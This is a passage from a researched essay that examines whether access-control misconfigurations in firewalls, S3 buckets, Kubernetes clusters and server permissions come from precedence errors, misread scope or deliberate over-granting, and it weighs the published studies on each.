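| OpenBSD, campus | 94 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PIX, second business | 36 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

All 16 conflicts were in one ACL of 141 rules, and they involved only nine of those rules. The nine rules deal with ICMP, the protocol behind pings:

- Rules 1 to 4 accept ICMP traffic to four individual machines.
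- Rules 5 to 8 deny pings and traceroutes (which map the path to a machine) to the two networks that contain those machines.
- Rule 9 accepts all ICMP traffic.

Yuan and colleagues thought that the list "probably does not have any misconfigurations", and the rules support this. Rule 9 would let most ICMP traffic reach the four machines anyway, so rules 1 to 4 add only an exemption from the denies below them. An administrator who believed that a deny always wins would have had no reason to write rules 1 to 4. The figure of 16 conflicts is also too high. Eight are correlations, and the other eight pair rule 9 with each rule above it. Four of those rules are accepts, like rule 9, so they don't conflict with it.

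The policy violations were more clearly faults, and the ones that Yuan and colleagues describe do not involve rule order. On the campus firewall, the administrator had written a comment about wanting to deny all unroutable packets, which carry addresses that nobody should be using on the public internet. The rules denied the three private ranges, but other rules accepted name lookups and time-synchronization traffic from any address, including blocks that were unallocated at the time, such as 2.0.0.0/8. No rule denied those blocks, so a different precedence scheme would not have helped. One of the PIX firewalls explicitly denied only two of the three private ranges, and none of the three firewalls had a rule to protect the firewall itself.

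Eight violations are a very small sample. If rule order caused 31 percent of all violations, a sample of eight would still include no such case about one time in 20. That calculation treats the eight as independent, but they come from only three networks, so even if none of them came from rule order, a share above 31 percent would be hard to exclude.

### How common conflicting overlaps are

Mondal and colleagues counted overlaps on a much larger scale. In the wide-area network of a major cloud provider, 69 of 237 ACLs (29 percent) had at least one overlap, and 48 of those had more than 20. One list that filters traffic from an outside network had over 100 overlapping pairs. On a university campus, 37.7 percent of 11,088 ACLs had conflicting overlaps, and 27 percent of those had more than 20 conflicts.

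Mondal and colleagues conclude that changing such lists by hand is "perilous". When two rules overlap, the treatment of some traffic depends on which rule wins, so people can make a precedence error, but the overlap doesn't mean that anyone has made one. For example, the nine ICMP rules probably contain no mistake, even though they contain a dozen genuine conflicts.

People can misjudge which rule wins only when two rules conflict, so the 62.3 percent of campus lists without a conflicting overlap cannot contain a precedence error, at least not between two of their own rules. The share of lists with such an error is therefore at most 37.7 percent for the campus and 29 percent for the cloud provider.

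Mondal and colleagues also give a lower figure for the campus, 18.6 percent, which leaves out pairs in which one rule covers everything the other covers and more. They want to exclude simple cases, such as a rule that permits traffic between two machines alongside a rule that denies everything. In most lists, such a pair is an exception followed by a default.

The 18.6 percent figure is not a tighter ceiling on errors, because it also leaves out shadowed rules, where the lower rule covers a subset of the traffic that the upper one covers. The two-line example with the open MyDoom port would not count towards it, although it is a clear case of misplacement. Separating shadowed rules from ordinary exceptions would require splitting the subset pairs by whether the broad rule is above or below the narrow one, and Mondal and colleagues do not report that split.

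### Asking about one packet

If people are bad at working out where a rule belongs, a tool can ask them an easier question. For the MyDoom rules, a tool like Clarify, a prototype by Mondal and colleagues, could show the administrator a packet from 192.168.1.5 to port 3127 and ask whether it should be allowed out. The answer determines whether the deny rule goes above or below the accept rule, and the administrator can give it without knowing whether the device applies the first or the last matching rule.

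Longer lists need more questions, but not many more. The method picks out the existing rules that overlap with the new one and starts with the middle rule of that group. It finds a case in which the new rule and the middle rule would give different results, and asks the administrator which result is right. If the new rule should win, it has to go above the middle rule. If the middle rule should win, the new rule has to go below it. Each answer eliminates about half of the remaining positions. With k overlapping rules there are k + 1 possible positions, so the number of questions is at most

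log₂(k + 1), rounded up

That makes five questions for 20 overlapping rules and seven for 100. The method works only if a single position for the new rule does everything the administrator wants. If the new rule should take precedence over a rule low in the list for some traffic but not for other traffic, no position works, and the administrator has to rewrite the rule.

The published version of Clarify handles only two positions, the top and the bottom of the list, and Mondal and colleagues tried it on routing policies instead of ACLs. The tool built 14 lists for an invented network of three routers and asked 17 questions in the process. The language model wrote every new entry correctly on the first attempt. The researchers call their work a "toy demonstration" and say they need much more experience with real operators. It is not yet known whether busy administrators answer such questions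 correctly, or whether they end up with fewer errors than they would by editing the list themselves.

### Changing the precedence scheme

Researchers can test more directly whether precedence causes errors by changing only the precedence scheme. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) did this with Windows file permissions in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*. In Windows, each permission rule applies to a user or group, and to a file or folder. When two conflicting rules cover the same file but different users or groups, the deny rule wins. When one rule covers a folder and the other covers a file inside it, the rule for the file wins.

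The researchers built an alternative in which the more specific rule wins in both cases. A rule for one person overrides a rule for a group she belongs to. The deny rule wins only if neither rule is more specific overall, for example when one names a more specific user and the other a more specific file.

The participants were 54 students in technical subjects who had never worked as system administrators. The researchers divided them into three groups of 18:

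- One group used the normal Windows permissions screen with the Windows scheme.
- One group used a grid with the Windows scheme. The grid shows the permission that results from all the rules, with a green square if a user can open a file and a red one if not.
- One group used the same grid with the specificity scheme.

Each participant played a teaching assistant who looks after a music department's file server, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. In about ten minutes of training, the experimenter explained that rules can combine to produce an unexpected result, but not how the scheme works. Six of the tasks involved a conflict between rules. The percentages show how many participants completed each one correctly:

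| Task | Goal | Grid, specificity | Grid, Windows scheme | Windows screen and scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | user keeps his access despite joining a group that has none | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| Kent | reverse of Charles: the group's deny should apply | 50 | 88 | 78 |
| Lance | user has no access to a folder, although one of his groups can read a file in it | 94 | 39 | 0 |
| Adria | reverse of Lance: the user should have access | 61 | 83 | 39 |
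| Jana | user gets access to a file that one of her groups may not open | 89 | 11 | 44 |
| Pablo | same structure as Jana | 72 | 22 | 39 |
| All six | | 70.4 | 41.7 | 33.3 |

On the grid, changing the scheme raised accuracy by 28.7 percentage points. Replacing the Windows screen with the grid and keeping the Windows scheme raised it by only 8.4 points. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the same team's conference paper on the experiment, reports that the scheme made a statistically significant difference in five of the six tasks. The largest gap was 78 points, in the Jana task.

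The experiment shows that a precedence scheme can cause errors, but it is less clear how many participants misjudged which rule would win. Under the Windows scheme, adding an allow for Jana does not give her access, because the deny for her group still applies. On the normal screen, many people thought they had finished at this point, which is a true precedence error. On the grid, Jana's square stays red, so participants could see that she still had no access. Yet only 11 percent of them completed the task, compared with 44 percent on the normal screen. Many of the failures on the grid were probably not misjudgements. To succeed, participants had to remove the deny for the whole group or take Jana out of it, and either change can affect other people or other files.

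The choice of tasks also affects the size of the gap. About three-quarters of the 28.7 points come from two tasks, Jana and Pablo. The other four form two pairs with opposite goals, so each scheme has the advantage in one task of each pair. Across those four, accuracy on the grid averaged 65 percent with specificity and 54 percent with the Windows scheme. Reeder and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how often people face each kind of task in practice. Professional administrators who have learned the Windows scheme might also do better than students who had to guess it.

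Neither scheme is safer in every case. Under specificity, an old allow for one person can override a new deny for the whole group, as in Kent's task. Half the participants who used specificity got this task wrong, and anyone who overlooks such an allow leaves access open that should be closed. The Windows scheme tends to lock people out instead, but it can lead to excess access indirectly. An administrator who removes the group's deny to let Jana in may open the file to the rest of the group. Reeder and colleagues add that people who cannot get the policy they want may give up and set a looser one. An auditor would then see a broad permission and no conflict, and might well blame carelessness.

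### Precedence in cloud policies

None of these studies measures precedence errors in cloud access policies. The cloud provider's 237 lists filter traffic on its own network and are separate from the policies customers write for their files and databases. The Windows experiment is more relevant, because in AWS permission policies, too, a deny for a group overrides an allow for one of its members. But the experiment tested students on a simulated file server, so its results don't show how often cloud administrators make this mistake.

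A field study might look for allow rules that a deny rule elsewhere overrides. For example, an administrator may give a colleague access to a bucket without realising that another policy in the account denies it. Such mistakes would be hard to count. The colleague will probably complain and the administrator will fix the problem, so a snapshot of the policies would miss most of them. Many of the overrides it did find would be intentional, because a broad deny rule is usually meant to override any allow rules that people add later.

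Disagreements between a bucket policy and an S3 ACL are more likely to expose data. An S3 ACL can grant access but cannot deny it. A deny in the bucket policy overrides a grant in the ACL, but if the policy neither allows nor denies a request, the ACL's grant is enough to let it through. Someone who deletes a public allow from the bucket policy may therefore think the bucket is closed when an ACL that is still in force keeps it open.

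This administrator tried to block access and failed, just like the one who put the MyDoom rule in the wrong place. But this isn't strictly a precedence error, because only one rule matches the request. The administrator either forgot about the ACL or thought that a policy forbids whatever it doesn't allow. A scan of the internet for public buckets would not reveal the mistake, because it would record this bucket together with those that someone opened on purpose.

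### How often precedence is to blame

There is no basis for an estimate for cloud policies. For firewalls, the overlap counts give upper limits, but the true figure depends on how often people misjudge which conflicting rule wins, and none of these researchers measured that.

If every conflicting pair on the campus network independently had a 1 percent chance of being in the wrong order, at least 2 percent of all the lists would contain a precedence error. With a 10 percent chance, at least 12 percent would. In both cases, most of the faulty lists would be among the tenth that have more than 20 conflicts. These figures are only a rough illustration, because real conflicts are not independent, and one misplaced rule can clash with dozens of others. The three configurations that Yuan and colleagues examined suggest that pairs are rarely in the wrong order, but they are too few to establish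 the rate.

It is also difficult to identify a fault from the packets a firewall mishandles, since different faults can affect exactly the same packets, as Chen and colleagues point out. An auditor could close port 3127 by moving the deny rule, narrowing the accept rule or adding a new deny rule at the top, and a successful repair wouldn't show what the original administrator was thinking.

Researchers could look for these misjudgments by asking about existing rules the kind of question that Clarify uses for new ones. They could sample conflicting pairs of rules from lists in use, find a packet that matches both rules in each pair, and ask the person responsible whether the packet should get through and whether it does. If it should be blocked but gets through, the setting is wrong. An administrator who knew that it gets through has not misjudged anything, but one who expected it to be blocked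 may have misjudged either precedence or scope, so the researchers would also need to ask which of the two rules match the packet. An administrator who correctly answers "both" but expects the wrong rule to win has misjudged precedence.

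## The view that people misread what one permission covers

An administrator can also make a scope error, in which a rule conflicts with no other rule but lets in more people or packets than the administrator believes. The best-known example involves the name of a group in Amazon S3.

### Amazon's "Authenticated Users"

An S3 access control list (ACL) can hold up to 100 grants, each of which gives a permission, such as READ, to a grantee. According to AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview*, the grantee can be an AWS account or one of three predefined groups. The All Users group includes anyone in the world. The Log Delivery group lets S3 write its own log files to the bucket. The Authenticated Users group includes all AWS accounts, and anyone can open one for free.

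S3 checks that a request carries a valid signature from some AWS account, but that account doesn't need any connection to the bucket's owner. Rosén, in *A deep dive into AWS S3 access controls*, reminds readers that "authenticated" differs from "authorized".

The short list of grantees probably makes the misreading more likely. An ACL cannot name an individual user within an account, and none of the three groups stands for the owner's staff. Someone who wants to let colleagues in may well choose Authenticated Users because it sounds closest. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* gives an invented example as a warning: a company opens a bucket to the group so that colleagues can read a file, and an outsider reads it too. The example isn't evidence that anyone has done this.

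Voice of the DBA's *Who Are Your Authenticated Users?* (2019), a database professional's blog post about a breach at Dow Jones, provides some first-hand evidence. The blogger would have assumed that the Authenticated Users group covered only people in his own account, "my business partners and employees". He is only one person, and he is describing what he would have thought, not a bucket he exposed. Rosén calls the group "probably the most misunderstood" of the predefined ones and thinks that granting it access is likely the most common reason people find vulnerable buckets, but he gives no count to support either opinion.

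The obvious ways to check the setting don't reveal the mistake. A colleague with an AWS login can open the file, and S3 denies access when the owner tries the bucket's address in a browser without signing in. The owner would expect both results if the group contained only staff.

Researchers can miss buckets open to Authenticated Users for the same reason. In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, Continella, Polino and colleagues counted a bucket as public only if someone without a login could list its files, so they would have counted a bucket open only to Authenticated Users as closed.

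### Three exposures in 2017

In 2017 the security company UpGuard reported three cases in which this group had access to data that its owners presumably wanted to protect. The first was at Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. According to UpGuard's *Cloud Leak* (2017), any AWS user could download subscribers' names, addresses and the last four digits of their credit card numbers from a bucket called "dj-skynet". UpGuard's researcher Chris Vickery found the bucket on 30 May, and it was no longer open after 6 June. Dow Jones confirmed that the exposure affected 2.2 million customers, but UpGuard thought it could have affected as many as four million.

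Although the setting is well documented, it is unclear why someone chose it. UpGuard blames "process error" but does not report what the person who set the permission thought it meant. Dow Jones is very unlikely to have wanted every AWS customer to have its subscriber list. But without misreading the permission, someone could have selected the wrong group, copied an old script, or relied on strangers not guessing the bucket's name.

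Judging by the group chosen, a misreading is more likely than these alternatives. Anyone who wanted to share the files with the world could have used All Users, and there is little reason to choose Authenticated Users knowing what it means, since it keeps out only people who haven't signed up for a free account.

A single wrong click is also a less likely explanation than it seems. In an ACL, READ permission on a bucket only lets people list the files. To read a file's contents, they need permission from the file's own ACL or from a bucket policy. One line in an upload script could still have exposed everything, because a script can apply S3's ready-made `authenticated-read` setting to each file it uploads.

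The second case involved three buckets of internet posts that two US military commands had apparently collected. One bucket alone held at least 1.8 billion posts. UpGuard's *Dark Cloud* (2017) reports that all three were open to Authenticated Users. Someone who grants the same access three times probably has a settled belief about who the group includes or is working from a template. The person may also have thought a loose setting was harmless because the posts were already public. Vickery alerted officials in mid-September, and the Defense Department secured the data by 1 October, CBS News reported. The department evidently didn't want the buckets open once outsiders knew about them, but its response doesn't show what the person who opened them believed.

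The third case fits the view less well. UpGuard's *Home Economics* (2017) describes a bucket named "alteryxdownload", which belonged to the data analytics firm Alteryx. It held many releases of the firm's software, along with a 36-gigabyte marketing file from the credit agency Experian with details of 123 million American households. Alteryx may have opened the bucket on purpose so that customers could download the software, and an employee may later have put the wrong file in it. If so, nobody misread the permission. But customers without an AWS account could not have used the bucket, so whoever set it up may have thought that "authenticated users" meant Alteryx's registered customers.

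After the Dow Jones exposure, AWS emailed the administrators of accounts with publicly accessible buckets. AusCERT's *Insecure AWS S3 buckets* (2018) quotes the email, in which AWS said that there are good reasons to make a bucket public, such as hosting a website, but that some owners had done so by accident. AWS could see every setting but had to ask the owners to work out which ones they had intended.

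A new grant to the group would be better evidence of a deliberate choice than one from 2017. In its instructions, AWS now explains the group's name as "all AWS authenticated users" and tells owners to disable Block Public Access before they grant the group anything. An owner who has just turned off a setting with that name has had a fairly clear warning that the group is not private.

### The same group name on Google's service

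Kubernetes is software that runs applications on a group of machines called a cluster. Administrators control access to a cluster by giving each user or group a role, which is a set of permissions. One built-in group, `system:authenticated`, contains everyone who has proved their identity to the cluster. In the Kubernetes services of AWS and Microsoft, the group includes only identities that someone has defined for the cluster, but in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) it includes anyone with a Google account, as the company Orca Security warned in 2024.

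Google allows this because its customers can add any Google account to a project, so every account is a potential user. Logging in only identifies the account making the request, and the account's permissions determine what it can do. By default, the group can see only basic information about a cluster that is safe to make public. An administrator creates a danger by giving the group a more powerful role.

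An administrator who moves a cluster from the company's own machines to GKE may keep an access rule that was safe before. On GKE, the group named in the rule also includes people outside the company. Even a careful administrator could miss this, because the rule's wording is the same and they understood it correctly on the old cluster.

Orca scanned more than 250,000 GKE clusters and found 1,300, or 0.5 percent, in which the group had extra roles. In 108 of them, about one in 2,300 of those scanned, any Google user could take full control, list all the stored passwords and keys, or change or delete data throughout the cluster. *How the Sys:All Loophole Allowed Us to Penetrate GKE Clusters in Production* (Yakobi, 2024) describes a cluster belonging to a Nasdaq-listed company. Orca's researchers found keys to the company's S3 buckets in the cluster, and logs in those buckets contained administrator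 passwords for other systems.

Orca attributes the problem to a "likely widespread misconception" about who belongs to the group. That is plausible, but Orca inferred it from the settings. Neither Orca nor Yakobi reports asking administrators what they thought the group meant. The Nasdaq company worked with Orca to fix its cluster, which shows only that it didn't want the access to continue.

Orca also suggests that an administrator might give a role to the whole group to avoid assigning it to tens or hundreds of people one by one. The administrator may be deliberately granting too much access while also misunderstanding the grant's scope. They accept that many colleagues will get a role they don't need, but don't realise that strangers will get it too.

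In an advisory quoted by The Stack, Google calls these cases "authorization errors" and announces that, from version 1.28, GKE by default blocks new attempts to give the system:authenticated group full administrator rights. Administrators can still give the group other roles. Tenable's audit rule *4.1.10 Avoid non-default bindings to system:authenticated* advises against giving it anything beyond three default roles. A violation of that rule doesn't show whether an administrator misread the group's name.

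### Rules for replies that admit strangers

Administrators can also misread which packets a firewall rule covers. In *Beyond the Horizon*, presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Deng, Pu and colleagues searched the internet for one such error.

Suppose a company wants to let its staff browse the web and to block connections from outside. When an employee opens a web page, the request goes to port 80 on the web server, and the reply comes back from port 80. A stateful firewall records the request and lets in packets that belong to the same exchange. A stateless firewall checks each packet separately and keeps no record of which side started the exchange, so it needs a second rule to let in the replies by accepting incoming TCP packets from port 80.

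Whoever wrote this rule was thinking of web servers that answer requests, but the rule allows every TCP packet sent from port 80, and senders can choose which port they use. An outsider who chooses port 80 can start a new connection to a machine that the firewall is supposed to protect. Most connections from outside come from high-numbered ports, and the firewall still blocks those, so it appears to work.

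The same problem affects rules for replies from DNS and from the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks. Many stateless firewalls can refuse new TCP connections because the first packet of each carries a distinctive mark, but DNS and NTP normally use UDP, which has no such mark. An administrator with a stateless firewall would have to list the outside servers the company uses, which takes more work than accepting replies from anywhere.

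In August 2024, Deng and colleagues scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses from machines in five countries, looking for 15 types of service, including remote login, file sharing and databases. They sent packets from TCP port 80 or UDP port 53, the DNS port, to find services that replied to packets from these ports but not to packets from ordinary high-numbered ones.

A lost packet can make a public service look like a hidden one, so Deng and colleagues retested every candidate from high-numbered ports and removed those that responded. They repeated this until fewer than 1 percent responded. They then sent each remaining candidate a request that only the right kind of service would answer properly, and ran the high-port test again on those that did.

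The researchers found 2,488,958 hidden services in 15,837 networks. Even if 1 percent of these were false positives, the total would fall by only about 25,000. UDP services generally had higher ratios of hidden to public servers. There were 12.6 hidden NTP servers for every 100 public ones, but only 0.14 for web servers on port 80. The true total is probably higher, because the scan covered only 15 services and would have missed firewalls that accept replies from other ports.

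These results are better evidence of what administrators intended than a scan for open buckets would be, because hardly anyone would deliberately set up a database to refuse ordinary connections but accept strangers' connections from source port 80. Some administrators may know about the gap and tolerate it.

The number of services is a poor guide to the number of errors, however, because one rule at the edge of a large network can expose thousands of machines. 202 of the networks contained 83 percent of the affected machines, and a single Italian internet provider had 231,316 of them.

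Deng and colleagues suspect that administrators relied on the firewall and took less care with the services behind it. Of the 338 hidden MongoDB databases, 30 percent required no password, compared with 8 percent in a sample of public ones. Among hidden remote-desktop services, 29 percent ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, compared with 10 percent of the public ones. But the person who runs a database may not be the one who wrote the firewall rule, and machines behind sound firewalls may be just as neglected.

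### Where the faulty rules came from

Some people with the faulty rule had not written it. Oracle's cloud service supplied an Ubuntu image, a ready-made copy of the operating system that customers use to start virtual machines, with a firewall rule that accepted any UDP packet from port 123. NTP uses that port, so Oracle probably meant to let in replies from time servers. Every machine started from the image had the same gap. Customers inherited the rule, even if it began with one person at Oracle misjudging how much it allowed. Deng and colleagues reported the rule in October 2024, and Oracle removed it.

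In their corrected version of Oracle's rule, Deng and colleagues print port 53 instead of 123, apparently by mistake, so the rule would admit replies from DNS servers and not from time servers. They obviously know the difference, since they explain it elsewhere in the paper. But an auditor who found that line on a firewall, without the paper, might conclude that its author had confused the two services.

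Other administrators may have copied the rule from the internet. Deng and colleagues report that question-and-answer sites often recommend rules with this gap, especially for DNS and NTP, and that these answers are often the most popular. The votes are weak evidence that many readers didn't notice the problem, because people tend to vote for answers that get their connection working, as these do. Deng and colleagues don't estimate how many firewalls use rules copied this way.

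The researchers emailed the operators of all 15,837 networks and received questions, updates or thanks from 290 of them, although they give the number as 173 in their paper's introduction. Some recipients explained how the error had happened. The researchers wrote that the most common cause was "flawed stateless rules induced by carelessness", but they don't report how many recipients gave this explanation.

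"Carelessness" could mean either a slip or a scope error. Deng and colleagues give an example of a slip: an administrator wants to let visitors reach a web server on port 80 but enters 80 as the source port instead of the destination port. The rule then accepts incoming TCP packets from port 80. Another administrator might write the same rule deliberately to let in replies, and both might later say they had been careless.

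The consequences can help to distinguish a slip from a misreading. After a slip, ordinary visitors can't reach the website, so the administrator will probably look at the rule again soon. A rule for replies does what its author wanted and draws no complaints. Deng and colleagues also saw no sign of large-scale exploitation when they ran decoy machines for four months, so attackers weren't drawing attention to the gap either. A faulty rule that has been in place for years is therefore more likely to come from a misreading or an inherited setting than from a slip, unless the administrator later added the correct rule and forgot to delete the wrong one.

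One recipient already knew about the gap. Their Cisco firewall had a bug that stopped it from recognising the packets that open TCP connections, so they kept the loose rule and reported the bug to Cisco. They allowed the extra access deliberately, but the scan could not have distinguished their case from the others.

### Telling a misreading from a choice

The wording of a rule sometimes gives a hint. An administrator who enters "Any" as a destination, one of the errors that Wool counted, can see that the rule is broad. "Authenticated Users" and "from port 80" both sound narrower than they are, so a misreading is easier to believe. For most rules, though, an investigator needs evidence from outside the rule itself:

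| Evidence | Suggests a misreading | Suggests a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Comment beside the rule | "read access for staff" | "open to everyone until launch" |
| Ticket that requested the access | names a team and doesn't mention outsiders | notes the risk and accepts it |
| Owner's answer when asked who can get in | only staff | staff and outsiders |
| Owner's reaction to a warning | surprise, then a search for the same error elsewhere | a reason for keeping the rule |

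Comments and tickets are most useful if they were written before anyone discovered the problem, when the author had nothing to excuse. They can still mislead, as some did in the industrial firewalls that Ranathunga and colleagues examined. A comment such as "read access for staff" is also consistent with a slip, since the author might have meant to enter the company's own account and selected the group by accident. The Cisco case is unusually clear because the owner had filed a ticket about the bug and could explain why the rule was still there.

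How quickly an owner reacts is weaker evidence. Dow Jones, Alteryx and the Defense Department closed their buckets after UpGuard contacted them, but someone who had knowingly taken a shortcut would probably have done the same. A slow response doesn't prove that the owner wanted the access either. Four weeks after the warnings about firewalls, only 11 of the 202 worst-affected networks had fixed the problem. Deng and colleagues suspect that customers managed many of the devices, in which case the warnings may never have reached the people who could change the rules.

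It is better to ask owners who they think has access before telling them. Once they have read a warning that explains what "Authenticated Users" means, their answers can't easily reveal that they didn't know before.

S3 access logs can also help show whom the grant was for, because AWS marks the requests that needed an ACL to succeed. If all the legitimate ones came from the company's other accounts, the owner probably wanted to let in colleagues, and either misread the group's name or used it as a shortcut. If customers were regularly downloading files, as they may have been at Alteryx, the owner probably wanted to let in outsiders, and the error may have been storing a confidential file in the same bucket.

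## The view that people knowingly grant too much

The administrator who kept a loose firewall rule because of a Cisco bug knew what it let in. People may have granted many other loose permissions knowingly too. A broad permission works immediately, whereas a narrow one takes longer to write and may block something people need, so even someone who fully understands the rules can choose the broad one. Some of the firewall rules that accept "Any" service may be choices of this kind.

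### From an error message to a permanent wildcard

Suppose a developer writes a cloud program that stores uploaded images in an S3 bucket and then uses Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, to read any text in them. The program needs two permissions, `s3:PutObject` and `rekognition:DetectText`. The developer hasn't granted them, so the first upload fails with an "access denied" error. A colleague is waiting for the feature, so the developer adds a permission that looks right and tries again, but the program fails at the next step. After a few more attempts, the developer enters `s3:*` and `rekognition:*`, which allow every action in both services, and the upload works.

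The story is fictional, but the permissions come from an application that Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined in *Permissions on the Loose*. By their count, the two wildcards cover 305 operations, so the program has 303 permissions it doesn't need.

The developer would have to work out which two operations the program uses in order to narrow the grant later. Narrowing it correctly would have no visible effect, but a mistake would bring back the error message, this time for customers. A cautious developer will therefore leave the wildcards alone, and a successor who doesn't know why they are there has even more reason to do so.

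Users report blocked requests but rarely excess access, as Shen, Shan and Zhou point out in *Multiview* (2023). Access logs may not reveal it either. Xiang (2021), in *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation*, found that many programs leave important details out of these logs or record only refusals. Most tools for finding misconfigurations look for symptoms such as crashes or slow performance, which excess access doesn't cause.

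This asymmetry explains why loose permissions last, but it doesn't show that anyone chose them. If administrators accidentally make 100 errors that block access and 100 that allow too much, then fix 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second, an auditor will find 10 blocking errors and 90 loose permissions. The auditor might wrongly conclude that these administrators prefer loose permissions. Better evidence of whether people knowingly grant too much has to come from when they grant the access.

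### How administrators fix a refused request

In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (2017), Xu, Naing and colleagues studied cases in which a system had refused a legitimate user. A correct fix would have let that user in without granting any other access. According to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026), the sample contained 486 cases, some of them from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Administrators resolved 38.1 percent of these cases with a change that granted too much, a figure that Shen and colleagues quote in the *Multiview* paper.

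Administrators made many of these changes by trial and error. They didn't know what had blocked the request, so they tried one setting after another until it went through. Xu and colleagues argue that a fundamental reason is that the software doesn't give administrators enough feedback to understand the problem precisely.

People ask for help in public when they are stuck, so the sample probably leaves out many refusals that administrators resolved quickly. The rate for everyday work may therefore be lower than 38.1 percent. Forum threads are also more reliable evidence of what people did than of what they knew at the time.

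Some people grant too much access because they follow bad advice. Shen and colleagues cite a case in which the most popular answer to a question about the Apache web server was to switch off its access control completely. Someone who follows that answer may know exactly what it does, or may trust it just because many people voted for it.

In other cases the more permissive fix is less work. Shen and colleagues adapt an example from a real case in which Alice, a graduate student helping with admissions, needs to open `/Application/2021`, but only staff can. The administrator could write a new block of settings for that folder, but it is easier to give her the whole `/Application/` directory, which needs no new block, or to add her to the staff group. An administrator who opens the directory to save time has made a deliberate over-grant, while one who adds her to the group without thinking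 about what else staff can open has probably made a scope error.

### A message that names the missing permission

If administrators grant too much because they don't know what is missing, better error messages should help. For *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (2023), Shen, Shan and Zhou first read the source code of five widely used server programs. With default log settings, the programs logged nothing at between 14.1 and 64.7 percent of the places in their code where they could refuse access. Many of the existing messages left out who made the request, what operation they attempted, or which file or table was involved. The database PostgreSQL, for example, has 12 kinds of privilege, but its standard refusal message gives only the name of the table.

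The researchers built a tool, SecLog, that helps developers add the missing details. To test the improved messages, they randomly assigned 16 professionals to the original messages and 16 to the improved ones. Each person had up to 30 minutes for each of six problems taken from administrators' forums. A fix counted as insecure if it gave the blocked user, or anyone else, more access than the problem required.

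The group with the original messages made 27 insecure fixes in 96 attempts, or 28 percent. The group with the improved messages made one. The 27 fixes fall into four types:

| What the participant did | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Granted ALL privileges on tables, schemas or functions in the database | 18 |
| Granted one named privilege on every table or function in a schema | 2 |
| Deleted settings that restricted logins or applied to individual users | 6 |
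| Let every user on the machine read, change and run a configuration file | 1 |

The participants behind the first 18 over-grants must have known that ALL grants more than one privilege, but they didn't know which narrower permission would work. In the problem that half the group got wrong, the user needed only REFERENCES, a less common privilege for creating a table that refers to another one. Some participants tried SELECT and CREATE first and granted ALL when those failed.

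The six deletions are harder to interpret as deliberate choices. Four participants removed a setting that pointed to users' individual configurations, which stopped all of those configurations from working. They may have been thinking only of the one user who couldn't log in.

In optional interviews afterwards, participants who had granted ALL recognised that it was excessive and said they would have granted only the necessary privilege if they had seen the improved message. But people tend to agree with a researcher who has just shown them the right answer, so the other group's behaviour is better evidence. None of the 16 participants who saw the improved message granted ALL in the REFERENCES problem.

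Convenience could still have played a part. A message that names the missing privilege shows the administrator what to grant, but it also makes the narrow fix the quickest, since the administrator only has to type what the message suggests. Average diagnosis time fell by 64.2 percent. Separating the effects of knowledge and convenience would require a third group that knew the right permission but had to do extra work to grant it. The participants also had no other requests waiting, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a busy administrator would do.

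The *Multiview* experiment gave people a report listing several ways to fix a problem and who would gain access under each. The 20 participants, 11 professionals and nine graduate students, worked on five problems, some with the report and some without it. Fixes were insecure in 22 of 50 attempts (44 percent) without the report and in one of 50 (2 percent) with it.

In one problem, which resembled Alice's, four people without the report added the student to the group of admissions officers, who could also open financial records. In another, three people searched the web for the log message and copied a command that opened the directories to every user on the machine. The message specified the kind of permission that was missing but not the directory that lacked it, so they may have taken this shortcut without knowing that it granted too much. With the report, only one fix was insecure, and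 the participant who made it had paid the report too little attention.

### Unused permissions in serverless applications

Researchers set the problems in both experiments. Yeboah-Duako and Datta instead measured over-privilege, or excess access, in the policies of real serverless applications. These applications consist of short programs, called functions, that a cloud provider runs on demand. On AWS Lambda, the service in the study, each function acts under its own identity and needs permission for every file or database it uses.

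Their tool, PrivLess, estimates the needed permissions from the source code, before anyone runs the application:

1. It reads the configuration file to find the functions and the permissions that the developer granted, and expands each wildcard into the operations it covers.
2. It traces each function's code, including any other code the function calls, to find requests to AWS services.
3. It looks up the permission for each request in a table that the researchers compiled from AWS's software and documentation. A call to `s3.getObject` needs `s3:GetObject`, or `s3:GetObjectVersion` if the code asks for a particular version of the file.
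4. It corrects for likely errors. It drops an inferred permission that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application works without it. It also keeps some granted permissions that the trace didn't find. The function must already use the same service, no other function in the application can visibly need the permission, and a function that only reads data cannot keep a permission to write.

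The leftover permissions are the excess. The researchers found 3,363 serverless applications in public code on GitHub. They could analyse only those that ran on AWS, used one of three programming languages and had an access policy in their configuration. After some technical failures, 789 applications remained, containing 1,293 functions.

The developers had granted 538,390 permissions, and the applications needed 1,896. The possible reduction is therefore

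1 − 1,896 / 538,390 = 99.65 percent

The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. By the tool's count, 376 applications, or 47.7 percent, had more than they needed.

The total mostly reflects wildcards, not the typical application. The 184 applications with a wildcard among their permitted operations had an average of about 2,878 permissions, and the other 605 had about 15, so fewer than a quarter of the applications held 98 percent of all the permissions. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how many operations an asterisk covers, and the paper gives two figures for `s3:*`, 106 and 229. If AWS added 50 operations to S3, over-privilege would rise without anyone changing a policy. The median is a better guide to what developers usually do.

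Even without wildcards, the possible reduction was 61.78 percent. Much of this excess arose because 699 of the 789 applications shared one policy among several functions. In one of them, five functions create, list, fetch, update and delete records in a database. All five share a policy with six permissions, which makes 30 grants, but each function needs only one. Of the 25 unnecessary grants, 20 are permissions that another function needs, and the other five are a query permission that no function uses. The policy fits the application as a whole fairly well, and its author may never have thought about the functions separately. The application is a standard starter project, so anyone who built on it may have inherited the policy.

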